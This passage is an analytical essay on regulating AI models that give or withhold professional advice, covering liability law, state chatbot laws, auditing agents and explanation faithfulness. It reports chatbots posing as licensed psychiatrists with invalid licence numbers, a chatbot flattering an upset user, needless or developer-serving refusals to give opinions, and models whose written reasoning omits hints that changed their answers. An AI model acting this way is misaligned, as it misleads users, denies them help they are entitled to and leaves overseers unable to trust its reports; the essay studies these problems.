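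In a related article, *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt argues that regulators should start from these existing rules when AI gives the advice, since the patient needs accurate advice either way. Licensing can be applied to AI fairly well, and Haupt thinks a system that works without human supervision should need its own licence in advance. Discipline is harder to apply, because the threat of a sanction may make a doctor more careful but is unlikely to change a model's behaviour. A regulator could discipline the programmers instead, but this helps less when the behaviour comes from machine learning rather than from rules they wrote.

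Haupt assumed that AI would usually work under a licensed professional, who would remain responsible for the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough has no such professional to hold responsible.

### Why US courts rejected software malpractice

American courts have mostly refused to hold software makers to professional standards. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, traces the main exception to 1989, when a federal appeals court held computer consultants to a professional standard of care. Nearly every later court declined to follow it, usually on the grounds that programmers had no uniform training, binding industry standards or state licences.

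In 2014 a court gave another reason, which was that the consultants in the 1989 case had worked for an accounting firm, and accounting was already a recognised profession. Tobey thinks the court misread the earlier case, but that the distinction it drew could help people who sue over AI. If accountants who make software owe a professional duty, the maker of software that does an accountant's job might owe one too.

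It is plausible but far from certain that courts would treat AI developers as professionals. Writing software that does a doctor's job doesn't give programmers a doctor's training or licence, which courts have looked for. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession by licensing engineers, setting binding standards and having their peers investigate malpractice. Bryan Choi, another scholar, doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers yet, because the field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that licensing would help the field agree on some.

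Product liability might be an easier route because it doesn't require anyone to treat the chatbot as a vet. The owner of the dog on prednisone could argue that a chatbot is defectively designed if it gives a dose without asking what the dog weighs, since asking would have been a simple and safer alternative.

### The law in late 2026

Most of the new state laws deal with chatbots that pose as professionals. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Several forbid providers to let a chatbot claim to be a mental health professional. Colorado's, which takes effect in 2027, also covers claims to be a doctor, dietitian or lawyer. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" may be too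 strong, since Tobey and colleagues describe most of these states' mental-health laws as covering bots designed to provide mental health care or presented as able to provide it.

Some chatbots pose as professionals. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator told Emilie, a character presented as a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and tired. Emilie said she could assess whether medication would help and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other sites then gave a reporter false licence numbers.

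An early version of one New York bill would have gone further, making firms liable for "substantive" advice that only a licensed person may give and letting users sue for damages (Perkins Coie, *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*). In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez (2026) defended the bill as holding chatbots to the same standard as people who pretend to hold a licence. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) objects that the bill reached far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

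The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covers only impersonation. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day. A firm couldn't escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), the bill went to the Senate's Rules Committee in June 2026 and had not passed by then.

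The table shows how far each measure would apply to a chatbot that says it is an AI but gives an opinion without enough evidence.

| Measure | Main target | Would it cover the unsupported opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's companion-chatbot law | False claims to be a professional | Apparently not |
| New York bill, early version | Advice that requires a licence | Yes, if it caused damage |
| New York bill, amended | Impersonating a professional | Probably not |
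| Pennsylvania's suit | A chatbot posing as a licensed doctor | Probably not |
| Nippon's suit | Legal work by an unlicensed company | Possibly |
| A Florida pastor's suit | Harm from inaccurate medical advice | Yes |

The last case is the most relevant to withheld opinions. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If a court found for him, developers would have a reason to make their models send people to a doctor when a description isn't enough to base advice on, whereas laws against impersonation mainly give them a reason to add "I am not a doctor".

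OpenAI argues in the Nippon case that ChatGPT predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for what it sells. Whatever the court decides about intent, Nippon is right that liability can work without an AI system having its own bank account or licence, because the law could make the firm pay, as it does with other products. The case was still pending in October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states also sued OpenAI that month under consumer protection laws.

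Lawmakers would still have to decide which firm to hold liable. New York's amended bill applies to companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not to outside developers that license the technology to them. A small clinic that licenses a model can choose when to use it, but usually can't retrain it to detect missing facts. The developer can retrain the model, but would have less reason to do so under this bill.

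### When liability makes advisers too cautious

Fear of lawsuits can also lead advisers to withhold opinions they could safely give. Mansi and Riedl (2025) review research on defensive medicine in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*. Some doctors order extra tests to protect themselves, and others narrow their practice and refer more patients to specialists. These habits raise costs, and it isn't clear that they improve care. Doctors also misjudge their legal risk, and several studies found that changing the law had little effect on how they perceived that risk.

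Chow's rule shows how the same thing could happen with AI. If the user loses 10 from a wrong answer and 2 from a withheld one, as before, the system should answer when its confidence is above 80%. But the developer loses only 0.5 in goodwill when the system withholds an answer. How often the developer wants the system to answer depends on how much of the harm from errors it has to pay for.

| Developer's cost for each error | Confidence at which answering suits the developer |
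|---|---|
| 1 (some bad publicity) | Above 50% |
| 2.5 (a quarter of the harm) | Above 80% |
| 10 (all of the harm) | Above 95% |

The system answers too readily when its developer has almost no liability. Full liability makes it turn away people it could have helped, because the developer then pays for the system's errors but not for most of the harm caused when it declines to answer. In this example, the developer would choose the user's threshold only if it paid for a quarter of the harm from those errors. Nobody knows the real figures, so a court or legislature couldn't simply set the right fraction.

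Professionals face a similar imbalance, but they can't escape liability just by declining. A doctor who accepts a patient and then does nothing may be liable for neglect. More than half of the uncertain Dutch malpractice claims were about a test the GP had left out. Courts could treat AI similarly, by asking whether a system that withheld an answer suggested a sensible next step. Telling every user to see a doctor, without saying when or why, would then not protect the developer.

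### Independence from the user and the developer

Auditors have to be independent of the companies they audit, although those companies usually pay them. An AI system would need to be independent of both the user who wants a particular answer and the developer who wants customers.

ChatGPT's alleged reply to Dela Torre, which took her side when she was upset with her lawyer, is an example of the first problem. In one respect, though, a chatbot should be under less pressure than a law firm to please a client. Latham had one very large client with billions of dollars depending on the firm's opinion, while a developer with millions of users loses almost nothing if one of them leaves annoyed. The same model can also advise both sides of a merger, so it has no standing reason to favour either.

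This advantage disappears if the developer trains the model on users' ratings. The preferences most users share then shape its answers, even though no single user has much influence. The people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment liked wrong answers better than abstentions.

The developer's interests are less one-sided. When its model declines to answer, it may lose a subscriber but may also avoid a lawsuit. If users pay a flat monthly fee, the developer saves computing time when the model stops early, so it could gain from abstentions that a little more work would have avoided. Users can't easily tell such an abstention from an honest one, just as readers of an English council's accounts can't tell from the heading alone whether the auditor ran out of time.

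The conflict is sharpest when the question is about the developer. If someone asks ChatGPT whether they have a good claim against OpenAI, the answer "I can't assess that" would be convenient for OpenAI and might also be true. An outsider could test this by asking about several companies using the same facts. If the model declines to give an opinion more often when the defendant is its developer, missing evidence can't be the whole explanation.

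That test is a reasonable substitute for independence, but someone other than the developer has to run it. Levy reports that California passed a law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit. A similar audit could cover unsupported answers and needless abstentions. It would be better if developers didn't choose their own auditors, since the auditors need to be independent too. Chinmayi Sharma would also protect independence inside the company by licensing engineers, who could refuse an order to release a carelessly built system because obeying might end their careers.

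### Getting the evidence

An auditor can write to the client's bank and a GP can listen to a patient's chest, but a chatbot often has only what the user provides. Dela Torre allegedly gave ChatGPT her correspondence with her lawyer, but a letter that mentions a release is poor evidence of what the release says.

Mansi and Riedl asked ten physicians what could go wrong with an imaginary AI system that recommended drug doses from medical records. The physicians worried that the data would leave out physical examinations, bedside conversations, and patients' social or psychological problems, and they pointed out that the records contain mistakes. Most of the ten probably had little experience with such a system, so the interviews show what problems doctors expect but not how often those problems occur.

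Agents (AI systems that can use tools and act over many steps) can close part of this gap. With the user's permission, an agent could open the release, search the court's docket or compare a wholesaler's ledger with its bank statements. Memory would let it notice that a cough the user mentioned two weeks ago hasn't gone away. An agent still can't make anyone hand over a document, and access to more records doesn't guarantee that it will notice that something is missing. When Felizzi and colleagues replaced 60 medical images with blanks, their model answered at least 54 of the questions about them.

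It also matters who wrote the records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts the conditions for accepting an assurance engagement, such as an audit, to claims about what agents have done. The people making a claim must first specify the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. The claim is then judged supported, contradicted or undecidable.

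In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before it is sent, through a separate authorisation server. The records are the agent's own log, the server's list of approvals and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

- **One email matches in all three records.** It met the policy, but the claim about the whole month still depends on the other emails.
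- **Another email has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window.** The gateway delivered it, and the server has no approval for it. If the server's records are complete, this one email contradicts the claim.
- **A third email went out during an hour for which the server's log is lost.** No surviving record contains an approval, but there may have been one. The verdict on this email is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

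The last verdict is very close to a disclaimer of opinion, and an AI system could use it. Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that no one can support such a claim without an independent record of the agent's actions. If the agent's log is the only record, nobody can tell whether the agent logged every email in a given month or left one out. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the entries, but not that the list is complete.

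An AI adviser has the same difficulty when all its evidence comes from the person asking. A merchant's spreadsheet may be internally consistent and still omit half the debts. One statement directly from the bank helps the adviser more than additional files from the merchant.

A firm that uses an AI can have the power to get a statement from a third party. An audit firm's AI agent could send a bank a confirmation request under the firm's contract with its client, and an unemployment office's agent could send questions to an employer with the state's authority. The bank or employer would be answering the firm or the state, so it makes little difference that software wrote the letter. This doesn't help a person who consults a chatbot on their own. In that case, the best substitute is probably for the chatbot to ask for the specific document it needs, such as "please upload the release you signed",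 and decline to judge the case until it arrives.

Better access to information about users brings more responsibility. Nippon alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. A developer whose system retains information about its users and reads their files will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known what information was missing.

### Many copies of the same adviser

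Second opinions are useful because professionals make different mistakes. Suppose each of two doctors misses 10% of serious illnesses. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the patient instead gives the same description to two copies of an AI model that also misses 10%, the second copy will probably miss nearly everything the first did, so both will miss close to 10%. Two different models that each miss 10%, and share half of their misses, would both miss 5%.

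Different models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Some overlap is unavoidable because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so checking an answer with another company's model may be less reliable than it seems.

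In one small example, all five models made the same unnecessary recommendation for the patient with stomach pain after a "possibly spicy" lunch. A patient who consulted all five would have found their agreement convincing.

If a developer makes a popular model more cautious about giving opinions, millions of people could lose access to the same kind of advice on the same day. A company whose auditor is too cautious can look for another, but someone who uses chatbots at work, at the bank and on a pharmacy's website may not realise that all three run on the same model.

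Doctors aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. The sameness of copies also has a large benefit, because testing one copy reveals a lot about the others. A medical board can't retest every doctor each month on five-day coughs, but a developer can test a model on thousands of cases and correct every copy at once. This makes licensing the system more practical than it sounds, if the licence covers a particular version and the developer repeats the tests after each update. For second opinions, it would be safer to ask a person, or at least to give the second model evidence that the first didn't have.

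### Can a model say why it is unsure?

An auditor who disclaims an opinion has to give the reasons, and a reader can usually check them. A model can write equally good reasons, but they may not be what led it to abstain.

The evidence on models' explanations in general isn't encouraging. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The study looked at reasons for giving an answer, not for withholding one, and both models are now old. Still, a model that leaves out what changed its answer could also leave out what made it abstain.

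Research on abstention also suggests that a model's accurate statement about the evidence can be a poor guide to what it does next. In the payphone problem, a small model correctly identified a missing fact and then invented it.

EARS trained Shopify's assistants to explain their abstentions, but it doesn't show that they abstained for the reasons they gave. Several large models had to agree on the reasons in its training examples, and their agreement shows only that a reason suits the request.

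Whenever possible, a model that declines to give an opinion should give a reason the user can check. If it tells a dog's owner, "The dose depends on her weight, and you haven't told me what she weighs," the owner can check that against the conversation without knowing anything about the model. The owner can't check a claim about the model itself, such as "My training data doesn't cover this drug well." For claims like this, a tested figure from the developer, such as how often the model is right about that class of drugs, would be much better evidence than the model's own account.

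The owner can also test a reason of the first kind by supplying the weight. If the model then gives the dose, the stated reason was probably the real one, or at least a sufficient one. If it abstains again and cites a different missing fact, the first reason was incomplete. A developer can run this test on thousands of cases by removing one fact from each, recording what the model cites as missing, and then restoring the fact.

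Professionals don't always know or admit their real reasons either. Latham's lawyers said the tax law prevented them from giving the opinion, but two courts still had to examine how they had reached that view. A developer can rerun a model's decision with one fact changed, which a court can't do with a law firm's decision.
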